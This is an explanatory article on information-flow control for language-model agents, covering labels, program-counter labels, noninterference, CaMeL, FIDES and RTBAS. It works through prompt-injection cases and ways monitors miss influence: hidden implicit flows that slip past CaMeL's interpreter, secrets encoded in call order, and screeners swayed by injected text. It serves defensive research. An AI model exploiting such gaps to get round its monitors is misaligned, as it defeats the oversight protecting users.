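# Implicit Flows and Side Channels in Information-Flow Control for AI Agents

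## Agents, untrusted data and information-flow labels

Information-flow control is a set of computer security methods that label each piece of data, carry the label over to whatever a program computes from it, and block operations that would send the data where it isn't allowed to go. Designers of operating systems and programming languages have worked on it since the 1970s, mostly to stop secrets from leaking. More recently, several groups have applied it to AI agents, which are programs that let a language model choose and call tools, such as ones that read email or send money, to carry out a user's task. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and the labels help keep that text from steering the agent's actions.

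Labels track copied data well, but data can also influence a program without being copied, by determining which branch runs, how often a loop repeats, or whether an action happens at all. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. A side channel carries information or influence through an effect that nobody modelled as an output, such as the time a program takes. Both problems are older than language models, and they also occur in agents that label their data.

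### The agent loop and prompt injection

A language model only produces text. To build an agent, a developer describes the available tools in the prompt, and the model can then either answer in plain text or produce a structured request to call a tool with certain arguments. The surrounding program carries out or refuses the request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. The program sends the model the conversation so far. If the model requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. When the model answers in plain text, the loop ends and the user gets the answer.

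Every message in the conversation has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but the program joins all the messages into one string before the model processes them. The model therefore receives a sentence from a fetched email in the same string as the user's instructions, and may obey it. This is prompt injection, in which text in the data an agent reads makes it act on the wishes of whoever wrote the text instead of the user's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, which the user types in, from indirect injection, which an adversary plants in a web page, email or document. Information-flow control addresses indirect injection.

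Costa and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. A model trained to resist such instructions will often ignore this one, and a filter may catch it, but neither is guaranteed to stop the attack. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's message, the language model, the system prompt and the tool descriptions can be trusted. The attacker can tamper with anything that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot observe the exchanges between the program and the model.

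### Labels, joins and sinks

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about adding the method to the company's agent software, divides it into labelling data on arrival, propagating the labels, and checking them before acting. A label records whether a value is trusted or untrusted (its integrity) and whether it is public or private (its confidentiality). Labels depend on the data's source, not its content. For example, the server through which agents read GitHub can mark issues from a public repository as public and untrusted, and those from a private repository as private and trusted.

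An ordering, written ⊑ and read "may flow to", defines which flows are safe. Public ⊑ secret, because putting a public fact in a confidential file harms nobody. Trusted ⊑ untrusted, because a trusted value can go anywhere that untrusted values are acceptable. Flows in the opposite directions are dangerous. On both axes, the higher label is more restricted. This can be confusing, because security researchers also call trusted data "high integrity" even though it is at the bottom of the order.

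When a program combines two values, the result's label is the join (written ⊔) of their labels, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. Trusted ⊔ untrusted is untrusted, and public ⊔ secret is secret. If labels have both parts, the join is taken separately for each part, so combining a (trusted, secret) value with an (untrusted, public) one gives (untrusted, secret). A set of labels with such an ordering and joins is called a lattice, or strictly a join-semilattice, since the method needs no operation other than the join.

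Richer labels work the same way. Confidentiality can be a set of permitted readers, and the join is then the intersection of the sets. In an example from Microsoft, an agent answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex sales figures that Marco may not see yet, and Marco has also emailed Alex. A reply based on both emails gets the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority. Integrity can also be a set of possible authors, with union as the join.

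Labels become coarser when data passes through a language model. When a program adds two numbers, it gives the sum the join of their labels. But there is no reliable way to tell which sentences of a long prompt shaped a model's response, so Costa and colleagues give the response the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. One untrusted email in the conversation therefore makes every later response untrusted.

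The program checks labels at sinks, which are tool calls or outputs, before an action goes ahead. Costa and colleagues give two policies. A consequential call, such as a payment, may proceed only if the call itself and all its arguments are labelled trusted. The call's own label reflects what the model had in its context when it chose the call. A call that sends data out may proceed only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read the data. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) builds the check into a programming language as `assert`, which compares a value's label with a required label and stops execution if the value may not flow to the required label.

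### The invoice example

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay an invoice if the supplier's email says it is overdue. The agent's actions amount to this program:

```python
invoice = find_invoice("INV-17")                 # user's own records: trusted
email = read_latest_email(invoice.supplier)      # supplier's text: untrusted
overdue = ask_model("Is it overdue?", email, bool)   # untrusted
if overdue:
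    send_money(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)    # both arguments trusted
notify_user("Invoice checked")
```

The third line passes the email to a language model that can answer only true or false. The payee and amount come from the user's records, so every argument of `send_money` is trusted, but the email still determines whether the money is sent.

An explicit flow occurs when one value is copied or computed from another. The third line contains an explicit flow because the agent computes `overdue` from `email`, so `overdue` also gets the untrusted label. If the agent also took the account number from the email, a second explicit flow would carry the supplier's text into the payment. The account number would then be labelled untrusted, and the check at `send_money` would refuse it. Labels on values are well suited to stopping this attack, in which a forged email redirects a payment to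 the forger.

The influence of `overdue` on the payment takes a different form. No character of the email reaches `send_money`, so a check on the arguments passes, but the email determines which branch the program takes. This is an implicit flow, in which a value decides which instructions run though the program never copies it. Recording this influence requires another label, attached to the current point of execution. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back*, a tutorial by Vassena, Russo and colleagues that extends their 2019 conference paper, describes the standard device, the program-counter label. When control flow depends on a value, the monitor joins that value's label into the program-counter label, and results computed inside the branch inherit it. In the invoice program, the fifth line would then run in an untrusted context even though its arguments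 are trusted. When `overdue` is false, however, the fifth line never runs, so there is no call to check, even though the absence of a payment is also an effect of the email.

A side channel is an observable effect outside the modelled outputs that carries information or influence. A supplier could send a forty-page email that slows the third line enough for the payment to miss the bank's cut-off time. Someone watching encrypted traffic between the agent and the bank could tell from the message sizes that a payment took place. Costa and colleagues do not model timing or the length of network packets.

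Whether a channel counts as a side channel depends on what the model treats as an output. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines an attacker who sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, another who also sees when each step happens, and a third who also sees which requests the agent's monitor refuses. The timing of a payment is a side channel under the first definition but an ordinary observation under the second. An implicit flow can also act through a side channel, as when a branch on untrusted data makes a program run longer but has no other visible effect.

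The invoice agent is not defective, because the user asked it to take the email into account. But a supplier who wants the money early can write "overdue" even when it is false, and the agent will pay the right amount to the right account too soon. This matters little for a routine bill, but it matters more if the user disputes the invoice or if the payment empties the account before the rent is due.

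### Noninterference

Noninterference is the property that changing the restricted inputs changes nothing in the outputs they are forbidden to affect. Vassena and colleagues trace it to a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. Its usual statement compares two runs of the same program. Let P take a public input p and a secret input s, and let public(·) pick out the outputs that an outsider can see. P is noninterfering if, for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′,

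public(P(p, s)) = public(P(p, s′)).

Someone who sees only the public outputs then learns nothing about the secret, because every other value of the secret would have produced the same outputs. This guarantee fails if the fourth line of the invoice program tests `account.balance > invoice.amount` instead of `overdue`. Suppose two runs differ only in the balance, which is above the invoice amount in the first and below it in the second. The supplier receives money only in the first run, and so learns whether the balance exceeds the invoice amount.

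For untrusted data the comparison has the same shape. Let P take a trusted input t and an untrusted input u, and let trusted(·) pick out the outputs that untrusted data must not affect, such as the list of payments. The requirement is that, for every t, u and u′,

trusted(P(t, u)) = trusted(P(t, u′)).

In the original invoice program, the user's request and records form t and the email is u. The program makes a payment when the email reads "this invoice is three weeks overdue" but not when it reads "no hurry", so the property fails.

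Most classical results are about secrecy. Vassena and colleagues explain their monitor with secret and public values, and Dongol states noninterference for an attacker who tries to learn the user's data. Even for agents, Costa and colleagues define their formal guarantee over the labels public and secret; it is explicit secrecy, a weaker property that ignores what the choice of execution path reveals. Such results carry over to integrity by substitution:

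| In a result about secrecy | Read for integrity |
|---|---|
| secret input | untrusted input |
| public output | trusted output |
| secret data must not reach public outputs | untrusted data must not affect trusted outputs |
| the attacker observes public outputs | the attacker supplies untrusted inputs |
| the supplier learns something about the balance | the supplier's email triggers a payment |

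Garby and colleagues cover both secrecy and integrity with a single definition. They fix a level n and call two program states indistinguishable at n if they agree on every value whose label may flow to n. The ideal form of noninterference then requires that states indistinguishable at n lead to results indistinguishable at n. This is the secrecy property when n is public and the integrity property when n is trusted.

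The substitution preserves the mathematics but changes the role of the observer. In a secrecy result, the observer may be someone watching the public outputs, whereas in an integrity result it is only a way to compare two runs, and the harm occurs whether or not anyone looks. A delay of a few milliseconds therefore matters for secrecy if an attacker can measure it, but for integrity only if acting late leaves the user or another system worse off.

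Both formulas assume a program that always finishes and gives the same output for the same input. Termination-insensitive noninterference (TINI) compares only runs that both finish, probabilistic noninterference (PNI) compares probability distributions over outputs, and a combined version (TIPNI) allows for both nontermination and randomness.

Full noninterference is stricter than most users of agents would want. Dongol's example is a calendar assistant that replies to emailed meeting requests with its owner's free times, whoever sends the request. Noninterference forbids this disclosure even though the owner intends it. For integrity, the property would require an invoice agent to ignore the email its task depends on. Costa and colleagues also reject the property as too restrictive, because in practice it would bar an agent from making any call with public effects once it had read something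 secret. Dongol proposes comparing the agent with a reference version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text, and counting only the leaks that the reference version lacks. A program can also include an explicit step, called endorsement, that relabels a chosen untrusted value as trusted.

### The dual-LLM design and CaMeL

If one untrusted email in the conversation makes everything after it untrusted, an agent that reads email can soon do little else. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM design to avoid this problem. A privileged model plans actions and calls tools without processing untrusted data, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes storing the quarantined model's results in a memory that the privileged model can handle only by reference.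 For example, the privileged model can have a summary sent to a colleague without the summary's text entering its prompt.

An injected instruction can still corrupt the quarantined model's answer. If the email in the invoice example contains an instruction to transfer the entire balance, the quarantined model cannot make the transfer, but the instruction may cause it to answer true. An attacker can do more when the answer is free text. For example, a poisoned calendar entry can change the wording of a message that the agent was already going to send. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the design also does not solve tasks in which the untrusted data itself specifies the required sequence of actions.

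CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues presented with Google DeepMind in 2025, builds on the dual-LLM design. Its privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a complete plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The restrictions exclude arbitrary `while` loops, among other constructs (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Because the privileged model has to write the code that processes tool results before any result exists, it needs to know the structure of each tool's output in advance, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out.

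A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches a tag to every value, called a capability in CaMeL, that records the value's sources and who may read it. The interpreter also keeps a graph of how values depend on each other. To get information from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model like an ordinary function and stores the answer in a tagged variable. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that takes the requested call, its arguments and their tags and returns a decision to allow or deny the call.

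Nikolaou and colleagues give a short plan of this kind. It reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message about a meeting to that address. The recipient's tag shows that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy can refuse the call. In the invoice program, the tags on payee and amount give a policy no grounds for refusal, because the supplier's email affects only the condition of the `if` and the privileged model wrote both outcomes into the plan.

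The fixed program and the policies are separate protections. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their CaMeL agents without policies, so only the fixed program protected them. Tool results could still affect which planned branches an agent took, but could not add a call that the program did not contain.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the agent loop, in which the model picks one action at a time rather than following a program written in advance. The planner, the part of the agent that manages the conversation, maintains a label for the conversation as a whole. When a tool returns a result, the planner checks each field and leaves it in the conversation if its label may flow to the conversation's current label. It moves every other field, along with its label, into a fresh variable and puts only the variable's name in the conversation. The conversation's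 label therefore doesn't change, and the model can still pass the variable by name to another tool. The planner substitutes the contents just before the call, and the policy check uses each substituted argument's own label. A policy for sending messages can thus require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body.

Two special tools give access to the variables' contents. The model can use `inspect` to bring a variable's contents into the conversation, which raises the conversation's label. It can use `query_llm` to ask a quarantined model a question about the contents. The planner can specify the form of the answer, such as a single true or false, and stores the answer in a new variable.

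Costa and colleagues work through a task similar to the invoice one, in which the agent reads three emails and creates a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. In the invoice task, an agent using their system, FIDES, looks up the invoice, whose trusted fields stay visible, and fetches the email, whose body is stored in a variable that the model cannot see. It uses `query_llm` to ask whether the invoice is overdue. The model cannot choose its next step from a variable name alone, so it calls `inspect` on the answer, which adds one untrusted true or false to the conversation and makes the conversation untrusted. If the model then requests `send_money`, the request is also labelled untrusted, as are any arguments the model writes itself. CaMeL's plan contains this branch as an explicit `if`, whereas here the language model makes the choice internally between turns of the loop. Under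 a policy that requires a trusted call, FIDES blocks the payment even if the supplier's email is honest. To handle such cases, Costa and colleagues add a value's type to its label, so that a policy can accept a call that depends on one untrusted true-or-false answer and refuse a call that depends on untrusted free text.

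## When untrusted data decides which action is taken

Checking the arguments of `send_money` does not detect the email's influence on whether the payment happens, so a monitor has to record why execution reached the fifth line of the invoice program. In a program with an explicit `if`, the program-counter label is enough to record this. If a model picks each action, there is no `if` to inspect, so the monitor has to use the label of everything the model saw.

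### The program-counter label

Garby and colleagues credit the program-counter label, written pc, to Dorothy and Peter Denning's treatment of information flow, which dates from 1977. It starts at trusted, since no untrusted data has yet influenced the path, and in the invoice program it changes as follows:

| Line | pc while the line runs | Label of the result or call |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoice = find_invoice(...)` | trusted | trusted |
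| 2. `email = read_latest_email(...)` | trusted | untrusted |
| 3. `overdue = ask_model(...)` | trusted | untrusted |
| 4. `if overdue:` | trusted, then raised for the branch | condition: untrusted |
| 5. `send_money(...)` | trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted | untrusted ⊔ trusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted |
| 6. `notify_user(...)` | trusted | trusted |

On the fourth line, the monitor saves the old pc, joins the condition's label to it, and uses the result as the pc inside the branch. The payment therefore counts as untrusted, and a policy that allows only trusted calls blocks it. After the branch, the monitor restores the saved pc, because the program reaches the sixth line regardless of what the email contains.

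*SPA* (2026) describes a verifier that walks through an agent's plan in order, and its rule for labelling a step puts the whole procedure in one formula. If step s uses the variables x₁, …, xₙ, and λ(x) is the label of x, then the step's effective label is

λ_eff(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

The verifier allows a tool call only if this label satisfies the tool's policy. The rule covers loops as well as branches. If a plan makes one payment for each line of the supplier's email, every payment is untrusted, even if all its arguments are trusted.

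When one condition sits inside another, the monitor joins their labels rather than replacing the outer label with the inner one. Suppose the branch on `overdue` contains another test, `if invoice.amount < 500`. That condition is trusted, but untrusted ⊔ trusted is still untrusted, so the monitor keeps track of the email's influence. For the same reason, a program must endorse `overdue` before branching on it to permit the payment. In Garby and colleagues' calculus, an endorsed value gets a label at least as high as the current pc, so endorsing the amount inside the branch would change nothing.

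Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter also takes the condition into account. In their example, an injected instruction tries to make the agent email an outsider the word "rich!" if the account balance exceeds a threshold. The address and the text are constants, but the condition depends on the secret balance, so CaMeL refuses the call. An interpreter could refuse the invoice payment in the same way. Labelling what a branch does is easier than accounting for what the program skipped, because a monitor that follows only the path taken can miss a skipped assignment.

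### When a model makes the choice

When an agent picks its actions one at a time, the branching happens inside the model, so the agent never executes an `if`. Costa and colleagues label every reply with the join of the labels of all its inputs, and this label serves as the pc label. The requested call inherits it, as does every argument that the model writes out itself.

The simplest planner described puts every tool result straight into the conversation. In the invoice task, the user's request and the invoice record are trusted, so the model's call to read the supplier's email is trusted too. The email then makes the conversation untrusted. If the model next calls `send_money`, the call is untrusted, and so are the payee and the amount, even if the model copied them exactly from the trusted record. The policy requires the join of all these labels to be trusted, so the loop aborts. The monitor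 reaches the same verdict as for the fifth line of the program, without finding a branch.

Garby and colleagues make the correspondence exact in their calculus, where the rule for receiving a model's reply sets pc to the label of the conversation that produced it. If the reply is code, all of it runs under that pc.

The branch in the program ends before the sixth line, so that line is trusted again. A conversation has no natural end point like this, so every action after the email stays untrusted, including the message telling the user that the agent has checked the invoice. Programmers can create an end point with `fork`, an operation from Garby and colleagues that evaluates an expression in a copy of the conversation, then restores the original conversation and its label. It returns the answer as a value with its own label.

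Joining every input label is sound because any text that could have changed the reply was in the model's input, and its label is therefore part of the join. This is true however the model weighs its inputs, even if an injected instruction has taken complete control of the reply.

The drawback is that the label also covers actions that the untrusted data didn't influence. If the user writes "show me the supplier's latest email, then pay INV-17", the payment doesn't depend on the email, but the policy blocks it because the email is in the conversation. In one task that Costa and colleagues ran, the user had already named the Slack channel, but the agent fetched a list of channels anyway, which made the context untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, calls the general effect "label explosion". When every output has every label, the labels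 no longer distinguish one output from another. According to the paper, finding a more precise way to pass labels through a language model remains an open problem.

FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted data in variables, but the context's label is then accurate only if it covers everything the model can still see. Costa and colleagues print a trace in which the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. A planner that hides untrusted fields fetched the messages, and the model saw a list of variable names for each channel instead of the contents. One list was empty, and the model added Alice to that channel. The context was still labeled trusted, even though the choice depended on the lengths of the lists, which anyone who can post in a channel can change.

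### Keeping only the influential inputs

If the whole context gives too high a label, one remedy is to work out which inputs mattered and join only their labels. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a subset of the messages that influences the model's response, then has the model regenerate the response from that subset alone. If the user asked for the payment regardless of the email, the model can write the same request without seeing the email, and the new request gets a trusted label. If the payment depends on the email, no subset without the email should produce the same request, so the label stays untrusted.

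Regenerating the response matters more than searching for the subset. Suppose the supplier's email and a notice from the user's own accounting system both say the invoice is overdue. Removing either one leaves the response unchanged, so a test that removes one message at a time could wrongly conclude that neither influenced it. But a response generated from the notice alone depends only on trusted text.

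The search can be slow because it has to compare responses for many subsets. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that even the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. They also point out that the method labels only the response and doesn't define how the label should pass to a tool call.

Their own system, RTBAS (Robust Tool-Based Agent System), works in this order before each model call:

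1. A screener reads the full history and marks the regions that seem relevant to the next step.
2. The system joins the labels of the marked regions.
3. It replaces every message whose label may not flow to this join with a blank placeholder.
4. The model chooses its tool calls from what is left, and the system checks the joined label against each tool's policy. If a call fails, the user decides whether it goes ahead.

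Zhong and colleagues compare the joined label to a program-counter label. They argue that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, because the model never receives text above the label its calls will carry. The agent may fail at its task if the screener wrongly drops the email, and the user gets an unnecessary confirmation request if the screener wrongly keeps it.

That argument covers text that reaches the model, but not the screener's own decision, which is based on everything, including the untrusted text. Suppose a sentence in the supplier's email leads the screener to classify the email as unrelated to payments. RTBAS removes the email, leaving the model with the user's request, the invoice and a placeholder. If the model guesses that the invoice is overdue, the payment carries a trusted label and goes through without confirmation. The supplier can't rely on that guess or use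 this route to change the payee, but the email has still affected whether a "trusted" payment happened, through an implicit flow in the choice of what to hide.

The channel is narrow. Once the system has picked a label, the text given to the model depends only on that label and on messages that may flow to it. Hidden text can therefore affect the model's reply only through the choice of label and the number and position of the placeholders. With four labels (trusted or untrusted, public or private), the choice carries at most two bits per model call, but an attacker who can influence many calls can get up to two bits from each.

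Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model prompted to name the relevant regions. The other uses attention scores, which estimate how much the loss on an output would change if part of the input were missing. A small open model, OPT-125m, computes the scores on transcripts that GPT-4o or Claude produced. For inputs and tool calls that depended on each other, 14% of scores for GPT-4o and 44% for Claude were below 0.2. So were 74% to 86% of scores for unrelated pairs. A classifier trained on these scores was right 81% of the time on test data. With that error rate, the redaction step is essential, because a system that used the scores to lower a label but left the text in the prompt would let real influence through under a trusted label.

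Methods that judge influence from a single run can also miss some of it. Suppose the email reads "no hurry" and the agent doesn't pay. The agent wouldn't have paid without the email either, so comparing the two cases shows no influence. But a different email would have led to a payment, and noninterference requires the agent to act the same way whichever of the two emails it receives.

*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much a span of input influences a model by slightly perturbing the span's numerical representation and observing how far the model's output distribution moves. If the distribution barely moves, the span counts as carrying little flow. This measure is finer than a yes-or-no judgement, but testing small changes around "no hurry" may reveal little about how the model would have responded to "three weeks overdue".

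### What explicit secrecy requires

Costa and colleagues keep the join of the whole context as the label for model replies, rather than a looser label, and claim only explicit secrecy for it. Schoepe and colleagues formulated this property in 2016 for systems that track copied data. It concerns the datastore, the memory that tools read from and write to, such as a mailbox, bank records or a page on a website.

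Each variable in the datastore is either public or secret. Two datastores d₁ and d₂ look alike to the observer, written d₁ =_L d₂, if they agree on every public variable. Every step the agent takes has a function g that describes the step's effect on the datastore:

- If the agent queries the model or finishes, g(d) = d.
- If the agent calls a tool f with arguments a, then g(d) is the datastore that f leaves behind when it runs on d with those arguments.

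For several steps in a row, g is the composition of their functions. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every starting datastore d₁ and every partial run from it with function g,

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂.

The same g appears on both sides, so the definition takes the steps that the agent performed from d₁ and applies them to d₂, even if the agent would have taken different steps from d₂.

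A short trace shows what this leaves out. The user tells the agent to request a later due date if the bank balance is too low to pay the invoice. The tool `check_balance()` reads the secret balance and changes nothing. The tool `request_extension()` takes no arguments and adds a line to the invoice's page on the supplier's portal. That page counts as public because the supplier can see it. The datastores d₁ and d₂ differ only in the balance.

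| Step | Run from d₁ (balance too low) | Run from d₂ (balance sufficient) |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests `check_balance()` | datastore unchanged | datastore unchanged |
| The model reads the result | datastore unchanged | datastore unchanged |
| The model picks its next action | `request_extension()` adds a line | the agent finishes, datastore unchanged |

Let g₁ and g₂ be the functions for the left-hand and right-hand runs. g₁ adds the same line to the portal whichever datastore it is applied to, so g₁(d₁) =_L g₁(d₂). g₂ changes nothing, so g₂(d₁) =_L g₂(d₂). Both runs therefore satisfy explicit secrecy. But the supplier sees g₁(d₁) in one case and g₂(d₂) in the other, and these differ by a line. Anyone who sees the line learns that the balance is too low. Noninterference fails because it compares these two results.

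Read literally, the definition permits even more than this. Tool results enter the conversation, which is separate from the datastore, and g treats a call's arguments as constants. Suppose the model reads a secret balance of 1,200 and writes "1,200" in an email to the supplier. The function for that call puts "1,200" in the email whatever datastore it runs on, so g(d₁) =_L g(d₂) and the formal condition holds, even though the agent has copied the secret into the email. The condition does catch a tool that itself reads the balance from the datastore and writes it to a public page. The labels in the planning loop are stricter here than the definition. The email's text inherits the conversation's secret label, so the confidentiality policy blocks sending it to anyone not allowed to read it.

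Costa and colleagues state that their labelled loop can enforce explicit secrecy, but they don't present this as a numbered theorem with a proof. They also assume that the model is deterministic, so it always gives the same reply to the same conversation. The definition of explicit secrecy relies on this assumption because g must be the single effect that a step would have on a given datastore. Agents in use usually sample their replies at random, so a definition for them would need to compare probabilities.

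### An integrity check and a confidentiality guarantee

The formal claim for FIDES covers only secrets, not decisions about which action to take. FIDES still blocks the invoice payment because its integrity policy covers those decisions by also checking the label of the call itself.

The confidentiality policy has no matching requirement. It checks only the labels of the arguments, and `request_extension()` takes no arguments. The integrity policy is also satisfied, because the bank balance is trusted, so FIDES allows the call. The planning loop then marks whatever the tool writes as secret, because the decision was secret, but the supplier can still open the page.

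For `send_money` and some other tools, Costa and colleagues' experiments used a variant of the integrity policy that checks only the call's label, not its arguments. Under this variant, a payment the model chose in a trusted context could go to an account number taken from an untrusted email, provided the number stayed hidden in a variable until the call. The variant stops the implicit flow but lets the explicit one pass, which is the reverse of the usual weakness of argument checks. Their general version of the policy checks both the label and the arguments.

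In their introduction, Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for one particular agent loop, but in their discussion of related work they call its guarantee explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues' own text supports the second description. They use the word "non-interfering" for the effect of a single path, and they state that an observer may learn something from which path the agent takes.

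### Whether noninterference is too strict

Costa and colleagues aim only for explicit secrecy because they expect noninterference to block every call with public effects once the agent has read a secret. They note the same compromise in TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, and in web browsers.

The argument is right for the simplest planner. Once the secret enters the conversation, every later decision may depend on it, so a monitor that enforces noninterference has to block every later public action.

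The argument that noninterference would be too restrictive is less convincing for FIDES, which can store a secret result in a variable so that the model chooses its next call without seeing the secret. If the agent stores the bank balance this way and then downloads a public price list, the balance hasn't influenced the choice of call or its arguments, so noninterference doesn't require blocking the download. The restriction would begin when the model inspects the variable, or when something visible about the hidden result, such as its length, varies with the secret. However, Costa and colleagues used variables in their experiments only to hide untrusted data, never to hide secrets, so the results don't measure how restrictive this alternative would be.

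Garby and colleagues provide some evidence that a stronger guarantee can be usable. They prove a form of noninterference for every program in their calculus that doesn't use endorsement, and their agent still completed more than half of a set of banking tasks with endorsement switched off. This property allows leaks through nontermination, and the restrictions that mattered in these tasks mostly concerned untrusted data, so the results are only indirect evidence about secrets.

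For some tasks, Costa and colleagues are right whatever the design. A user who tells the agent to ask for an extension if the balance is low wants a public action to depend on a secret. Noninterference forbids this unless the program contains an explicit step that releases the information. Explicit secrecy allows the action without such a step, but Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run then cannot tell an intended release from a leak.

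How much this matters depends on who controls the decisions. The developer of a conventional phone app fixes its branches in advance, whereas text injected into an agent can add new ones. If an injected instruction can make the model choose among ten permitted calls four times, the sequence of calls can encode any four-digit code, even if no argument contains a secret. Requiring a trusted context for all of these calls prevents this, because the injected text would make the context untrusted. But the policy that Costa and colleagues used for `send_email` in their experiments accepts a call from an untrusted context if the confidentiality check passes. An attacker who receives several such emails could still learn a secret from which ones the agent sent and in what order, even if each email contains only text that the attacker may read.

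## Why a monitor misses the branch that did not run

The program-counter label covers what a program does inside a branch, but a branch can also influence a program by not running. If a plan changes a variable only when the supplier's email says "no hurry", an unchanged variable means the email said something else. A monitor that raises labels only when an assignment runs does nothing if the branch is skipped, so the variable keeps its trusted label. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974, and Dorothy Denning transcribed his example into ordinary program code in 1976. According to Garby and colleagues, other researchers rediscovered it decades later.

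### Two variables and two conditionals

The following version of Fenton's example replaces the `if` in the invoice program. As before, `overdue` is untrusted because it comes from the email, and the constants are trusted.

```python
wait = True
pay = True
if overdue:
    wait = False
if wait:
    pay = False
if pay:
    send_money(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
```

A variable assigned inside a branch gets the join of the pc and the new value's label.

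| Step | `overdue` is true | `overdue` is false |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `wait` = True (trusted), `pay` = True (trusted) | `wait` = True (trusted), `pay` = True (trusted) |
| First `if` | runs: `wait` = False (untrusted) | skipped: `wait` = True (trusted) |
| Second `if` | skipped: `pay` = True (trusted) | runs: `pay` = False (trusted) |
| Third `if` | runs: trusted payment | skipped: no payment |

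At the end, `pay` has the same value as `overdue` in both runs, but its label is trusted. The policy therefore allows the payment, although it would refuse the same payment placed directly under `if overdue`. The monitor misses the assignment that the program skips, which is `pay = False` when the invoice is overdue and `wait = False` when it isn't.

One variable is enough to get the payment through:

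```python
pay = True
if not overdue:
    pay = False
if pay:
    send_money(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
```

If the invoice is overdue, the program skips the assignment, `pay` stays trusted, and the payment goes ahead. If it isn't, `pay` becomes false and untrusted, so a policy could still catch a later use of `pay` in that run. The second variable in the longer program removes this trace.

*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) distinguishes "observable" implicit flows, in which the assignment runs, from "hidden" ones, in which the program skips it. A monitor that tracks only observable flows raises the variable's label when the program executes an assignment under a restricted condition. It never has to stop the program for a suspicious assignment, but it misses every hidden flow.

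### The flaw in CaMeL and multi-CaMeL

Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL's interpreter. The interpreter blocks the "rich!" email when the program tests the account balance directly, but they got the email through by routing the test through two variables. When the balance exceeds the threshold, the program skips the assignment that would have set the flag `rich` to false. The flag stays true and public, so the interpreter allows an email that depends on it. They also report a separate fault in how CaMeL handles explicit flows: an untrusted value becomes trusted when it is inserted into a string literal.

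How much the missed branch matters depends on who writes the program. CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan before it sees any untrusted data, so a supplier can't normally add extra variables to it. But programmers often write the one-variable version in ordinary code, setting a default and overriding it in a branch. If the plan contains this pattern, the supplier can exploit it just by choosing the wording of the email.

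The flaw can also leak more than a single yes or no. Suppose a plan compares each of the email's first twenty characters with every letter of a fixed alphabet. Before each comparison it sets a flag to true, and it sets the flag to false if the characters differ. If the flag is still true, the plan adds that letter to a string. On a match, the plan skips the assignment that sets the flag to false, so both the flag and the string stay trusted. The string becomes a trusted copy of the start of the email. A monitor with this flaw would allow such a loop, though a planner has little reason to write one.

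This possibility matters more when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL for systems in which a parent agent calls child agents as tools. The child's privileged model reads the parent's instruction but doesn't see the contents of the variables in which the parent passes data. The interpreter is supposed to refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output. If it missed the dependency in the character-copying loop, text from the email could become part of the child's instructions.

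Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits the limitation because it extends CaMeL's interpreter. Their security argument holds if the interpreter keeps tool outputs out of instructions, but the current implementation may not do so. They leave a stronger interpreter to future work.

### The no-sensitive-upgrade rule

One remedy is to stop the program when it tries to raise a variable's label inside a restricted branch. Vassena and colleagues credit this no-sensitive-upgrade rule to a 2009 paper by Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan, while Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues (2015), in *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, credit it to Steve Zdancewic. A program may assign a new value to x only if

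pc ⊑ λ(x),

where λ(x) is the label x had before the assignment. If the condition holds, x receives the new value, labelled with the join of the pc and that value's own label. Otherwise the program stops.

Under this rule, code in an untrusted branch can assign only to variables that are already untrusted. Those variables stay untrusted when a run skips the branch, so their labels are correct whether or not the branch runs.

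In the two-variable program, `wait` is trusted and the pc inside `if overdue` is untrusted. If the invoice is overdue, the monitor stops the program at `wait = False`, before the payment. It does so even though the new value is a constant, because the rule compares the pc with the old label of `wait`. If the invoice isn't overdue, the program finishes without paying.

The rule also stops harmless programs. Bichhawat and colleagues give an example that fits the invoice task with small changes:

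```python
note = "not due"
if overdue:
    note = "overdue"
if user_wants_report:
    write_report(note)
else:
    archive(invoice)
```

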